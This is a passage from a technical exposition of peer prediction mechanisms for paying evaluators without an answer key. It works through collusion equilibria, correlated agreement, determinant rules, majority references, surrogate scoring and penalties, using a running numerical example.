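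"Peer Prediction Without a Common Prior" deals with this by using the evaluator's own prediction as the benchmark. In its simplest rule, the evaluator forecasts a peer's reading once before seeing the item and once after, and the requester pays for both forecasts using a proper scoring rule. The requester never asks for a verdict. If the forecast probability of "defective" rises from 26% to 38.5%, she infers that the evaluator read "defective". Evaluators' prior beliefs can differ in any way, and the requester doesn't need to know them.

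Witkowski and Parkes also give a version in which the second question asks only for a verdict. This version requires the requester to know a minimum distance between the forecasts that the two readings would produce, which is 0.168 in the running example. Both versions work only if there are two possible answers and the requester can ask the first question early enough. A travel site can ask when a guest books a room and again after the stay, but a pollster can't ask early enough because people already hold their opinions when the poll begins.

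## Agreement without information, and how several tasks expose it

Under the quadratic score and the Peer Truth Serum, honesty pays an evaluator best if her peer is honest too. But evaluators can earn even more if they all give the same answer and never look at the items. In the running example, the average payments per item are:

| What everyone does | Quadratic score | Peer Truth Serum, with "defective" fixed at 26% |
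|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly | 0.63 | 1.17 |
| Always says "sound" | 0.91 | 1.35 |
| Always says "defective" | 0.24 | 3.85 |

Every row is an equilibrium. If Ben says "sound" about everything, Anna earns 0.91 under the quadratic score by doing the same and only 0.70 by saying "defective". The evaluators therefore don't need a secret deal to keep this up, and they avoid the work of examining the items.

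Updating the published frequencies makes the Peer Truth Serum less vulnerable. If everybody says "defective", its frequency rises and the reward for a match falls towards $1.00, which is less than honest evaluators earn. But until the frequency passes about 86%, saying "defective" every time still pays more than honesty.

With two evaluators, one item and two possible answers, no choice of payments solves the problem. If honesty is a strict equilibrium and the evaluators' readings are positively correlated, Anna would always do best to match Ben if she knew what he would say. Honest evaluators sometimes disagree, so in the running example their average pay is less than 26% of the payment for matching on "defective" plus 74% of the payment for matching on "sound". The larger of these two payments is at least their weighted average, so evaluators earn more than they would by being honest if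 both always give that answer. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, credit the general result to Jurca and Faltings.

A requester with more evaluators and more knowledge can do better. Kong and colleagues use the reports of all the other evaluators as the reference and choose the scoring rule to fit the evaluators' shared beliefs. When there are two possible answers, this method can generally make honesty pay more than every other equilibrium. Asking for predictions isn't enough by itself, because evaluators who all give the same answer earn the highest possible payment under the robust Bayesian Truth Serum, as Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) point out in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*.

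### Subtracting the agreement that anyone could get

Dasgupta and Ghosh's own remedy uses several items. Two evaluators who always say "sound" agree whenever they judge the same item, but they agree just as often when they judge different items. Honest evaluators agree more often on the same item, because both of them have looked at it. The requester can pay for the difference:

1. Anna and Ben both evaluate item 1. Anna also evaluates item 2, and Ben evaluates item 3.
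2. Each earns a dollar if their reports on item 1 match.
3. Each loses a dollar if Anna's report on item 2 matches Ben's report on item 3.

Honest evaluators agree on item 1 with probability 0.68. Their reports on two different items match with probability 0.26² + 0.74², or about 0.615, so they earn an average of 0.68 − 0.615 dollars, or 6.5 cents. If both always say "sound", they gain a dollar for matching on item 1 and lose a dollar for matching on different items, so they earn nothing. Tossing coins also earns nothing on average, whatever the odds of the coin, because the reports then match equally often on the same item and on different items.

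The evaluators mustn't know which items the requester will use for the reward and which for the deduction. In the full scheme, she uses each report equally often for both. Suppose Anna has read "defective" and says so. She matches Ben on the same item with probability 0.385 and on a different item with probability 0.26, so the report earns her 12.5 cents on average. Saying "sound" would lose her the same amount. After a "sound" reading, an honest report earns her 4.4 cents on average, and saying "defective" loses her 4.4 cents. The threshold is Ben's base rate of "defective" reports, which the last section identified as a safe choice, but here the requester doesn't have to know or publish that rate.

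Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that examining every item and reporting honestly is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium pays more. The proof assumes that each evaluator is right more than half the time, though their abilities may differ, and that they have no reason to treat one item differently from another before examining it. If everybody reports the opposite of what they see, they earn as much as honest evaluators, but they have to do the same work and also coordinate.

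The reward for effort is small when defects are rare. For evaluators with accuracy a and a base rate b of defects, the expected payment is 2(2a − 1)² × b(1 − b). If 1% of items are defective, this is 0.7 cents, and the requester would have to multiply the payments by about seven to cover an examination cost of 5 cents.

The payment per item also depends heavily on luck. At the 10% base rate, it averages 6.5 cents, with a standard deviation of 67 cents. Subtracting the average agreement over many pairs of different items, instead of the agreement on one pair, lowers the standard deviation to about 47 cents. Xu and colleagues mention a measure that addresses this concern, Measurement Integrity, which rates a payment rule by how closely actual payments follow the quality of the reports.

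A few trusted evaluators can remove the incentive to guess. Suppose Anna's peers all toss coins, but there is a small chance that her reference is a trusted evaluator who examines the items. Guessing earns her nothing with either kind of reference, while honesty earns something if the reference is trusted. Dasgupta and Ghosh conclude that any positive chance is enough, and that the requester needn't know which evaluators are trustworthy. But the requester must pay enough to cover the effort. If 1% of references are trusted, an examination that costs 5 cents requires payments about 77 times as large as those above.

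### More than two answers

With three or more answers, subtracting chance agreement can reward evaluators for blurring distinctions. Suppose they choose between "sound", "minor defect" and "serious defect", and honest reports on the same item are distributed like this:

| | Ben: "sound" | Ben: "minor" | Ben: "serious" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna: "sound" | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| Anna: "minor" | 5% | 8% | 7% |
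| Anna: "serious" | 5% | 7% | 8% |

Honest evaluators agree on 66% of items, and their reports on different items match 44% of the time, so they earn 22 cents. If both evaluators call every defect "minor", these rates rise to 80% and 52%, and they earn 28 cents, but the requester never learns which defects are serious.

Shnayder and colleagues' Correlated Agreement mechanism removes this temptation. For each pair of answers i and j, the requester calculates

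Δ(i, j) = P(Anna reads i and Ben reads j on the same item) − P(Anna reads i) × P(Ben reads j)

She treats two reports as matching whenever Δ is positive, even if the answers differ. In the example, "minor" from one evaluator and "serious" from the other occur together on 7% of items, while chance would produce 4%, so they count as a match. As before, she pays a dollar for a match on the shared item and deducts a dollar for a match between reports on different items.

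Honest evaluators now earn the sum of all the positive values of Δ, which is 0.28. No joint strategy can earn more, because even the best one collects only every positive value and no negative one. An evaluator who ignores her signal earns nothing on average. Shnayder and colleagues call this combination "informed truthfulness". With only two answers and positively correlated signals, the mechanism is the same as Dasgupta and Ghosh's.

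But calling every defect "minor" also earns 28 cents, so the payment gives evaluators no reason to separate minor defects from serious ones. This happens whenever two answers match the same answers from the peer. Grades from one to five may not have this problem. If each grade matches only itself and its neighbours, a one matches ones and twos, while a two also matches threes, so an evaluator who uses one grade for both levels of quality loses money.

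Shnayder and colleagues checked both conditions in data on 325,523 peer assessments of 104 questions from an online course provider. Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, extended to more than two answers, requires every answer to make all the others less likely. That was true of about a third of the questions with three possible grades and none with four or five. In roughly half of all questions, no two grades matched the same set of answers. Shnayder and colleagues treated students' reports as a reasonable guide to what the students thought.

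The requester needs to know only the sign of each Δ. If she doesn't know the signs, she can split the items into two halves and use the reports from each half to decide what counts as a match in the other. Evaluators gain little by distorting these estimates, because the table of matches that honest reports produce already pays them the most. The number of items that guarantees this grows with the cube of the number of possible answers. The signs must also be the same for every pair of evaluators. In *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Users*, Agarwal, Mandal and colleagues (2020) relax this condition by sorting evaluators into clusters, and find that even a few clusters can work reasonably well.

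### Multiplying two determinants

Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, honesty is the best choice against an honest peer but not against every peer. If Ben reports the opposite of what he sees, an honest Anna loses 6.5 cents per item on average and would earn more by reversing her reports too. Yuqing Kong's rule in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* makes honesty a best choice in both cases.

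For two answers, Anna and Ben both evaluate four items, which the requester divides into two batches of two. In each batch she counts how often each combination of reports occurs and calculates a determinant:

(both "defective") × (both "sound") − (only Anna "defective") × (only Ben "defective")

She pays each of them the product of the two batches' determinants. A batch's determinant is 1 if they agree on "defective" for one item and on "sound" for the other, −1 if they disagree on both items in opposite directions, and 0 otherwise.

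For honest evaluators, the expected payment is 4 × (0.10 × 0.58 − 0.16 × 0.16)², or about 0.0042, and no other strategy does better. Suppose Anna says "defective" after a share x of her "defective" readings and a share y of her "sound" readings. This multiplies the quantity in brackets by x − y, which is between −1 and 1. The expected payment is therefore multiplied by (x − y)², which is at most 1 and equals 1 when Anna is honest. If Ben reverses his reports, the quantity in brackets changes sign but its square stays the same.

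The rule that provides this guarantee gives evaluators a very weak incentive. If a score of 1 is worth a dollar, honest evaluators earn an average of 0.42 cents per set of four items. They receive a payment or a fine on fewer than 3% of these sets, and fines are nearly as common as payments. To cover an examination cost of 5 cents per item, the requester would have to make a score of 1 worth about $48. With three possible answers, the rule needs six items, and the expected payment in the example with minor and serious defects is about two thousandths of a cent.

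### Dividing by the square root of agreement

A simpler rule pays only for matches, and pays less for common ones. In *A Truth Serum for Large-Scale Evaluations* (Kamble, Marn and colleagues, 2018), the requester estimates f, the share of items on which two evaluators both give a particular answer. A match on that answer pays K/√f, where K is a constant the requester chooses. The requester estimates f from items that Anna hasn't evaluated, so Anna can't influence her own rates.

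In the running example, two honest evaluators both say "defective" on 10% of items and "sound" on 58%. If K is one dollar, a match on "defective" pays $3.16 and a match on "sound" pays $1.31, so the reporting threshold is 0.29. Honest evaluators earn $1.08 on average. If everyone always says "defective", f rises to 1 and each evaluator earns exactly $1.00.

Honesty pays best as long as the share of items on which Anna reads one answer and Ben the other is below the square root of the product of the two agreement shares. Here, 0.16 is below √(0.10 × 0.58), or about 0.24. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality ensures that the share never exceeds this limit, provided that all evaluators of the same item have the same probability of giving each answer.

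That condition suits questions such as whether a plumber arrived on time, but not questions of taste on which people differ systematically. The guarantee also requires many items in total, although each evaluator may evaluate just one. Kamble and colleagues compare honesty only with equilibria in which everybody uses the same strategy. They show that these equilibria can pay more than honesty by at most a small amount, which shrinks as the number of items grows.

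The four rules treat the distinction between minor and serious defects differently. These are the average payments in dollars, per six items for the determinant rule and per item for the others:

| Rule | Everyone is honest | Everyone calls all defects "minor" | Everyone always says "sound" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement minus chance agreement | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Correlated Agreement | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0 |
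| Determinant rule | 0.00002 | 0 | 0 |
| Square-root rule | 1.27 | 1.25 | 1.00 |

### How many items a rule needs

In *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026) asked how few items two evaluators must share for a guarantee as strong as the determinant rule's. They required that distorting reports never raise an evaluator's expected pay, however the two evaluators' signals are related, and that unrelated reports earn nothing on average. The number of items had to be fixed in advance.

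They proved that with three items or fewer, the only rules that meet these conditions are ones whose expected payment is always zero. With two possible answers and four or five items, only the determinant rule and rescaled versions of it meet them. With six items, other rules do too. One of these has an expected payment equal to the determinant rule's multiplied by a factor that grows as the two answers become less equal in frequency, and is 1.46 in the running example. Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule needs only one shared item and two others because it assumes that evaluators' signals are positively correlated.

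Aznag and colleagues also found a way to make the determinant rule's payments vary less. Four items can be divided into two batches of two in three ways, and the original rule uses only one of them. Averaging the payment over all three keeps the expected payment the same and gives the lowest variance possible with four items.

Kong (2026), in *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality*, extended these results to more possible answers. Two evaluators who choose from the same n answers need exactly 2n items, so five-star ratings need ten. If Anna gives one to five stars and Ben only says yes or no, no fixed number of items is enough, because Anna's expected payment would have to be zero whatever she did. Kong also reports a recent proof that honesty remains a best choice under the determinant rule even if Anna's report on one item can depend on what she saw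 in the others, as long as Ben treats all his items alike.

The requester can avoid some of these limits by letting the number of items vary. Aznag and colleagues construct a rule from the quadratic score that uses fewer than three items on average. It works for any number of answers, even when the number differs between the two evaluators. But a single payment may require many more items, which is a problem for a requester with a limited supply.

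### A cue that everyone can see

So far, an evaluator who doesn't examine an item has had no information about it. Gao and colleagues object that people can learn something from a quick glance. A student can see how long an essay is without reading it, and a reviewer can judge a restaurant's decor without eating there. Such features may reveal little about quality, but evaluators can use them to coordinate.

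Suppose the items are essays, half of them are long, and length is unrelated to quality. Evaluators who call every long essay "defective" always agree about the same essay and agree half the time about different essays. Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule pays them 50 cents per essay, nearly eight times what honest evaluators earn. The determinant rule pays them 25 cents per four essays, compared with 0.42 cents for honest evaluators, and the square-root rule pays them $1.41, compared with $1.08. If they instead choose a feature that 26% of essays have, they report "defective" as often as honest evaluators do and still earn 38 cents per essay under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule.

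Gao and colleagues prove that every rule that uses only the evaluators' reports has this weakness if the requester doesn't know how the evaluators' signals are related. Of any two kinds of information that evaluators could report honestly in equilibrium, one must pay at least as well as the other. If that one takes no effort to observe and the other does, all the evaluators are better off reporting the effortless one. The requester can't tell which kind she is getting, because she sees only the reports.

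The 2016 proof allows for extreme cases, such as a cue that everyone sees identically and that is unrelated to quality. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2020), in *Incentivizing Evaluation with Peer Prediction and Limited Access to Ground Truth*, describe a more realistic cue, which is somewhat related to quality and produces more agreement among evaluators than a careful reading does. They concede that a large class of students might not settle on the same feature. But students who each combined several features, such as length, spelling and vocabulary, could still arrive at similar grades.

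A shared cue also helps explain why Gao and colleagues found that peer rules need at least as many checks as constant pay. Suppose that examining an essay costs 5 cents and that the requester uses Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule with two dollars instead of one. When she checks an essay, she compares the evaluator's judgment with that of a trusted evaluator, who is also right 80% of the time. Honesty then earns 13 cents on average, and judging by length earns nothing. If unchecked essays pay a constant amount, effort is worthwhile for the evaluator once she checks 39% of all essays.

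If she instead compares evaluators with one another on the unchecked essays, honest evaluators earn 13 cents on every essay, or 8 cents after their costs. Those who judge by length earn a dollar on every unchecked essay. The requester must therefore check 92% of essays before honesty pays them better. Larger payments barely help, because they also increase the reward for judging by length:

| Payment for a match | Checks needed with constant pay otherwise | Checks needed with peer comparison otherwise |
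|---|---|---|
| $2 | 39% | 92% |
| $20 | 3.9% | 88% |

Dasgupta and Ghosh's finding that a few trusted evaluators are enough doesn't apply here. It assumes that evaluators who make no effort give unrelated answers, so one who starts working loses no pay. But when evaluators all judge by length, one who stops loses the dollar she was earning for agreeing with the others.

### Can the requester rule out the cue?

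Shnayder and colleagues reply that a cue is harmless under Correlated Agreement if the positive values of Δ add up to more for the signal the requester wants than for the cue. That is correct, but the running example is far from meeting this condition. If half of the essays have some feature, evaluators who recognise it only 68% of the time earn as much as honest ones. With two answers, even perfect evaluators can earn at most 50 cents, and evaluators can earn the same amount by reporting a cue that everyone sees the same way and that splits the items evenly. The reply is therefore most useful when cues are hard to agree on and careful evaluators rarely err.

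A requester who suspects that evaluators are relying on a particular cue can stop them from earning money by it. If she chooses all three items in Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule from essays of the same length, people who judge by length agree as often about different essays as about the same one, so they earn nothing. Honest evaluators still earn 6.5 cents, assuming length is unrelated to quality. But this works only for cues she has thought of and can measure.

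Gao and colleagues count only the checks, which is reasonable if the payments are grades or points but less reasonable if they are money. They suggest that the requester could make fewer checks by using the reports to decide where to check, checking more often where the reports show suspicious patterns.

Another scheme, which Gao and colleagues credit to de Alfaro and others, reduces the number of students who must be checked by trusted graders. The requester arranges students in layers and compares the top layer with trusted graders, so those students do best to grade honestly. Each lower layer is compared with the one above it. A student in the second layer gains nothing by judging essays by length, because the student she is compared with has read them. If each student is the comparison for three others, checking ten students supports 130 in three layers. The argument works only if the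 students know which layer they are in, and Gao and colleagues' comparison leaves out schemes that treat evaluators differently in this way.

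## Replacing the peer by a majority

Most of the rules so far compare an evaluator with one other person at a time, and in the running example an honest peer misreads one item in five. If several people evaluate each item, the requester can use their majority verdict as the reference instead. With three honest peers, the majority verdict is correct on 89.6% of items. This rises to 94.2% with five peers and 98.0% with nine.

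Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem describes this pattern. Schoenebeck and Tao explain in *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* that as a group grows, its majority becomes almost certain to be right if each voter is right more than half the time, and almost certain to be wrong if each is right less than half the time. The theorem assumes that voters report what they think and that their errors are independent.

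A more accurate reference makes pay depend less on luck. If half of the items are defective and a match pays one dollar, an honest evaluator compared with a single honest peer earns 68 cents per item on average, 18 cents more than someone who tosses a coin. She earns 80 cents when compared with a large honest majority, 30 cents more than the coin-tosser. Over ten items, replacing the single peer with the majority reduces the coin-tosser's chance of earning more than she does from about one in seven to one in 23.

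Averaging her score over many individual peers would make her pay just as reliable as scoring her against a majority, but unlike a majority, it can't change which report pays best.

A majority also tolerates more people who say "sound" whatever they see. With a single random peer, they undermine honest reporting once they make up about 26% of the group. A large majority reaches the right verdict on defective items until their share reaches 37.5%, after which it calls every item sound.

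### Leaving out the evaluator's own vote

An evaluator's own vote must not count towards the majority that determines her pay. Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla evaluate an item, with a 10% base rate of defects. As in the Peer Truth Serum, the requester pays $3.85 for a match on "defective" and $1.35 for a match on "sound". Anna's reading is "sound", and Ben and Carla report honestly.

| Ben and Carla say | Probability | Majority with Anna's vote | Majority without it |
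|---|---|---|---|
| Both "defective" | 0.056 | "Defective" | "Defective" |
| Both "sound" | 0.624 | "Sound" | "Sound" |
| One of each | 0.320 | Whatever Anna says | Tie |

If Anna's vote counts towards the majority, she matches it whatever she says when the other two disagree, so in that case she earns more by choosing the answer with the larger reward. Overall, she expects $1.45 from saying "defective" and $1.28 from "sound", so she reports a defect that she hasn't seen. If the requester leaves out her vote and breaks ties with a coin toss, she expects $0.83 from saying "defective" and $1.06 from "sound", so honesty pays best again.

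The reference should therefore be the leave-one-out majority, meaning the majority of all votes except the evaluator's own. With two other voters and a coin toss for ties, this is the same as picking one of them at random. So the requester needs at least four evaluators per item for the majority to be more accurate than a random peer.

Leaving out each evaluator's own vote means that evaluators don't always face the same reference. If three people say "defective" and two say "sound", those who said "sound" face a 3–1 majority for "defective", while those who said "defective" face a 2–2 tie. But two people who gave the same report always face the same count of other votes, so they earn the same amount if one coin toss settles any tie for both. Choosing a peer at random doesn't guarantee this.

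An evaluator's own vote matters less in a large group. Ten honest voters split evenly on only about 2.6% of items at the running example's accuracy, so an eleventh would rarely decide the verdict. Some real systems count the evaluator's own vote. In *Outsourcing Adjudication to Strategic Jurors*, Caragiannis and Schwartzbach study payments based on the share of jurors, including the one being paid, who voted the same way. One of their payment rules resembles that of Kleros, an online service that settles disputes by jury.

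### How the safe thresholds move

The table below shows how likely it is that the reference verdict is "defective" at the 10% base rate, given what an evaluator has read. All the other voters are honest.

| Reference | After a "defective" reading | After a "sound" reading | Over all items |
|---|---|---|---|
| One peer | 0.385 | 0.216 | 0.26 |
| Majority of 3 | 0.348 | 0.125 | 0.18 |
| Majority of 5 | 0.330 | 0.082 | 0.15 |
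| Majority of 9 | 0.315 | 0.046 | 0.12 |
| Very large majority | 0.308 | 0.027 | 0.10 |

The last row is the same as for an answer key because a very large honest majority is almost always right. Equal rewards still fail, since an evaluator who reads an item as "defective" expects the majority to say "sound" with probability 0.69. The problem is slightly worse than with a single peer, because a large majority hardly ever agrees with her by misreading a sound item, as a single peer sometimes would.

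Unequal rewards that work against a single peer may fail against a majority. For example, paying $1.86 for a match on "defective" and $1.00 for a match on "sound" puts the reporting threshold at 0.35. Honesty is the best choice against a single peer because 0.35 is between 0.216 and 0.385. But even a majority of three lowers the upper limit to 0.348, which is below the threshold, so evaluators hide the defects they find.

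By contrast, the five-to-one rewards from the answer-key example have a threshold of 0.167, which is too low for a single peer but works with a majority of three or more.

Replacing the peer by a majority can also make equal rewards work where they fail with a single peer. In the product example from Miller and colleagues, a rater with a bad impression sees only a 46% chance that another rater shares it. But 55% of raters dislike a low-quality product, so the majority of a very large group would identify it correctly. The rater is 79% sure that the product is low quality, so she expects such a majority to agree with her with that probability. Thirteen honest peers are enough to bring the probability of agreement just above one half.

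### Counting verdicts instead of votes

The range of safe thresholds shifts further when defects are rarer. If only 2% of items are defective and evaluators still misread 20% of sound items, honest evaluators will report "defective" for about 21% of all items.

The threshold must be between 0.203 and 0.245 against a single peer, and the frequency of individual reports, 0.21, is a good choice. It must be between 0.005 and 0.075 against a large majority, so a requester who switches to a majority but still bases her rewards on individual reports sets the threshold far too high. She pays $4.72 for a match on "defective" and $1.27 for a match on "sound". An evaluator who has read "defective" then expects to earn 36 cents by reporting it and $1.17 by hiding it.

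The requester should instead count how often the majority gives each report, and pay for a match in inverse proportion to that frequency. The majority says "defective" on 2% of items, so a match on "defective" pays $50 and a match on "sound" pays $1.02. After a "defective" reading, an evaluator expects $3.77 from reporting it and 94 cents from saying "sound". After a "sound" reading, she expects $1.01 from reporting it and 25 cents from saying "defective".

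With the right frequencies, a majority gives a much stronger incentive than a peer. Under these payments, an uninformed evaluator earns $1.00 per item on average with either reference. An honest one earns $1.04 against a peer and $1.60 against a large majority, so examining an item is worth 60 cents instead of 4. The requester's estimate of the majority's frequency could also be almost four times too high without making dishonesty pay, compared with only about 16% too high for a peer's. The drawback is that an honest evaluator collects the $50 on fewer than one item in 60.

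### Defects that most people miss

A majority is a poor reference if most evaluators miss the defects. Suppose 10% of items are defective, but only 40% of evaluators notice a defect, while 5% wrongly report one in a sound item. A single peer's report is still informative, because he says "defective" with probability 0.21 if Anna has read "defective" and 0.07 if she has read "sound". A threshold between these values therefore makes honesty pay. A large majority says "sound" about every item, so no choice of rewards can make honesty strictly better than always saying "sound".

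In this example the requester could change the voting rule, for instance by treating an item as defective if at least 20% of the votes say so. But she would have to know roughly how many people notice defects.

Schoenebeck and Tao describe a method from Prelec and others that doesn't require this knowledge. Like the Bayesian Truth Serum, it favours the answer that is more common than evaluators predicted. On a defective item here, honest evaluators would on average predict 13% "defective" votes, but 40% would vote "defective", so the method would correctly choose "defective". Riley (2015), in *Mechanisms for Making Accurate Decisions in Biased Crowds*, notes that such predictions can sometimes identify the right answer when the majority is wrong, but shows that under certain conditions they can't improve on majority rule.

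### When evaluators share a mistake

The high accuracy of a large majority depends on voters making independent errors. If something about an item misleads most people, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

Suppose that 10% of sound items and 10% of defective items are misleading, and that only 35% of evaluators read a misleading item correctly. Evaluators read other items correctly 85% of the time, so each still judges about 80% of all items correctly. The majority of a large group is now wrong about every misleading item. If 10% of items are defective, the majority calls about 18% of items defective, and half of those are sound.

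If evaluators are paid for matching the majority, then on a misleading item the 35% who saw correctly get nothing and the 65% who were wrong get the full reward. If they were paid for matching a random peer instead, those who saw correctly would still be paid 35% of the time.

Yet evaluators who can't recognise the misleading items now have a stronger incentive to report honestly. After a "defective" reading, an evaluator expects the majority to say "defective" with probability 0.52, up from 0.31 when errors were independent, so honest reporting has the higher expected payment even when the rewards are equal. The verdicts are worse even though the evaluators report what they see. Agreement between two evaluators also rises, from 68% to 72.5%, so a requester who judged quality by agreement would think it had improved.

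An evaluator who recognises a misleading item has a reason to lie. If she knows that an item is sound but looks defective to most people, she expects the majority to say "defective", and she earns more by agreeing. Her knowledge would be especially valuable to the requester, who can't get it from the majority. Olckers and Walsh likewise warn that when consensus is rewarded, people who expect it to be biased may bias their reports to match.

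The problem also affects rules for numerical forecasts. Lehmann describes "proper proxy scoring rules", which can score each forecast against the mean of everyone's forecasts. Under these rules, forecasters do best by being honest if they think the combined estimate is better than their own. A forecaster who thinks the group is too optimistic will score better by reporting a more optimistic forecast than she believes.

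Caragiannis and Schwartzbach simulated how such incentives develop over 50 rounds of voting by 100 jurors. Some jurors became more accurate when they worked harder, while others became less accurate, and none knew which type they were. After seeing how the others had voted, each juror decided how hard to work and whether to vote for or against her own reading.

Once the payments were large enough to make effort worthwhile, the majority usually ended up right if enough jurors were well informed. If too few were, the majority usually ended up wrong, and the well-informed jurors earned the most by voting against what they saw. Caragiannis and Schwartzbach also prove that reversing every juror's vote in an equilibrium gives another equilibrium, and that making no effort is always an equilibrium.

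### Paying for a forecast of the consensus

Miller and colleagues turned a report into a forecast of one peer's report. Kamar and Horvitz (2012), in *Incentives for Truthful Reporting in Crowdsourcing*, turn it into a forecast of the group's final answer. Their "consensus prediction rule" has two steps:

1. The system calculates how likely each final answer would be without the worker's participation, given what she reported.
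2. It works out the final answer from the other workers' reports and uses a proper scoring rule to score the forecast against that answer.

As in the peer-based version, honesty is an evaluator's best choice if the others are honest. With a large majority in the running example, the two possible forecasts are 0.308 and 0.027, which are further apart than with a single peer. Under the quadratic score, examining an item therefore earns the evaluator about 4.1 cents instead of 1.5.

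Kamar and Horvitz's main argument for the rule is fairness. The patent application *Hiring, Routing, Fusing and Paying for Crowdsourcing Contributions* (Horvitz and Kamar Eden, 2014) gives an example in which four workers classify a galaxy. The first, third and fourth say "elliptical", and the second says "spiral". To pay the first worker, the system forecasts from her report that the group will say "elliptical" with probability 0.85. The other three reports lead to "elliptical", so she receives a high score. After rescaling, the four workers earn 1, 0, 1 and 1. If the system had paired each worker with a random peer, each of the three who said "elliptical" would have had a one in three chance of being compared with the "spiral" report. Horvitz and Kamar Eden argue that fairer pay would attract competent workers to difficult tasks.

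Leaving out a worker's report is harder when the system hires workers one at a time and stops once the answer seems clear, since her report may be the reason it stopped. If the other reports don't settle the question, the system simulates further workers' reports and uses the most likely final answer as her reference. The worker therefore can't change her reference by ending the hiring early. The number of possible sequences of reports grows exponentially, so Horvitz and Kamar Eden suggest estimating that answer from a random sample of them.

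Like the rule of Miller and colleagues, this one requires accurate models that workers know and trust. A worker who can tell that an item is unusually difficult may gain by misreporting if the system's models don't account for this. Horvitz and Kamar Eden suggest letting workers report such information too. They also argue that ordinary workers are unlikely to exploit small errors in the payments, because the calculations are difficult and the gains small. This argument is weaker if workers can use software to do the calculations.

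In the technical report *Incentives and Truthful Reporting in Consensus-centric Crowdsourcing* (2012), Kamar and Horvitz tested the payments under both rules in a noisy real-world setting where workers and the system might not share the same beliefs. They concluded that the consensus rule was fairer.

### Correcting for the reference's errors

If the requester knows how often a reference is wrong, she can adjust the payments so that evaluators earn the same on average as they would with an answer key. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (Liu, Wang and Chen, 2020) develops this method for probability forecasts, but the formula also works for simple verdicts.

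Let m be the probability that the reference misses a defect, and f the probability that it calls a sound item defective. Suppose that, with an answer key, a report would earn a if the item were defective and b if it were sound. The requester pays

- if the reference says "defective": ((1 − f) × a − m × b) / (1 − m − f)
- if the reference says "sound": ((1 − m) × b − f × a) / (1 − m − f)

The answer-key contract paid five dollars for a correct "defective" and one dollar for a correct "sound". Using an honest peer, for whom m and f are both 0.2, the corrected payments are:

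| Her report | Peer says "defective" | Peer says "sound" |
|---|---|---|
| "Defective" | $6.67 | −$1.67 |
| "Sound" | −$0.33 | $1.33 |

A "defective" report earns an average of 0.8 × $6.67 − 0.2 × $1.67 = $5.00 if the item is defective, and nothing on average if it is sound. The five-to-one contract failed when the requester replaced the answer key with a peer, but it works with this correction, which raises the threshold from 0.167 to 0.30.

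The correction makes payments noisier because it divides by 1 − m − f, which is 0.6 for a single peer and 0.96 for a majority of nine. With the majority, a "defective" report would earn $5.10 or lose 10 cents. If m and f add up to 1, the reference contains no information and no correction is possible. This happens, for example, when a large majority misses every subtle defect, so that m is 1 and f is 0.

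Liu and colleagues use a random peer as the reference and estimate the peer's error rates from how often evaluators agree. The requester counts how often one, two and three randomly chosen evaluators all call the same item defective. In the running example, these shares are 26%, 10% and 5.84%. Together they imply that evaluators call 80% of one kind of item defective and 20% of the other. The requester can tell which kind is which just by knowing that fewer than half of the items are defective. With enough items and evaluators, honesty is the best choice whatever the others do, provided that their reports contain some information and that everyone treats all items alike.

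Liu and colleagues tested the method on 14 existing sets of forecasts and quiz answers, in which the majority was right about 58% to 96% of the questions. Under two common accuracy measures, the correlation between people's estimated and true scores was above 0.8 in nine of the sets. The next best method, a proxy scoring rule, reached that level in at most six. Because people had already given their answers, the test measured how well Liu and colleagues' method identifies accurate forecasters, but not whether it makes anyone more honest.

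The correction fails when evaluators share the same mistakes. Liu and colleagues assume that evaluators' signals are independent once the truth is fixed, and note that truthful elicitation without an answer key is impossible unless this holds. If one item in ten is misleading, as in the earlier example, the three shares become 26%, 12.3% and 8.3%. The requester would conclude from these that about 17% of items are defective, when only 10% are. The calculation counts sound items that look defective to most people as defective, and the payments then reward evaluators for reporting them that way.

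## Unequal rewards and penalties

The corrected payments for an honest peer included a fine of $1.67 for a "defective" report that the peer contradicted. Many systems that pay people for agreement also fine them for disagreement, and the fine is often larger than the reward. A fine that is the same for both answers doesn't change which one an evaluator prefers, but it can make her turn down the work. A larger fine for one answer discourages her from giving it.

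### How a penalty affects who takes part

Suppose the requester pays R for a match and deducts L for a mismatch, whichever answer the evaluator gave. The reporting threshold is still one half, as in plain output agreement.

The penalty matters if she can decline. She expects to gain from taking part only if her chance of matching the reference is above

L / (R + L)

This participation threshold is 50% when the reward R and the penalty L are both one dollar, and 75% when the penalty is raised to three dollars. If examining an item costs her c, the threshold rises to (L + c) / (R + L).

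When one answer is much more common than the other, a penalty larger than the reward can drive out honest evaluators and keep dishonest ones. In the running example, an honest evaluator matches an honest peer on 68% of items, while someone who always says "sound" without looking matches that peer on 74%. With a reward of $1 and a penalty of $2.50, the participation threshold is 71%. The honest evaluator loses an average of 12 cents per item and leaves, while the other earns an average of 9 cents and stays.

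Letting evaluators pass on an item after examining it doesn't solve this. With the same payments, an evaluator who suspects a defect would pass, because even a "sound" report has only a 61.5% chance of matching. The requester can't rely on passes to identify defects either, because if everybody passed on suspected defects, all the remaining votes would be "sound". A "sound" vote would then always win, so nobody would have a reason to pass.

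### Choosing a penalty that screens out weak evaluators

A penalty can select the more accurate evaluators on questions without a safe guess. *Dwelling on the Negative* (Witkowski, Bachrach and colleagues, 2013) analyses a task in which people rank two objects. If the objects appear in random order, neither answer is more likely beforehand. Each evaluator knows her own accuracy and can pass, spend c on examining the objects, or guess.

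An evaluator's quality is defined as twice their accuracy minus one. Someone who answers by tossing a coin has a quality of 0, and someone who is always right has a quality of 1. Two evaluators with qualities x and y give the same answer with probability (1 + xy) / 2. If a match earns T and a mismatch costs T, each evaluator's expected payment is Txy.

Suppose that qualities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the requester wants only evaluators whose quality is at least x*. She can find the right payment in three steps:

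1. If only those evaluators take part, their average quality is (1 + x*) / 2.
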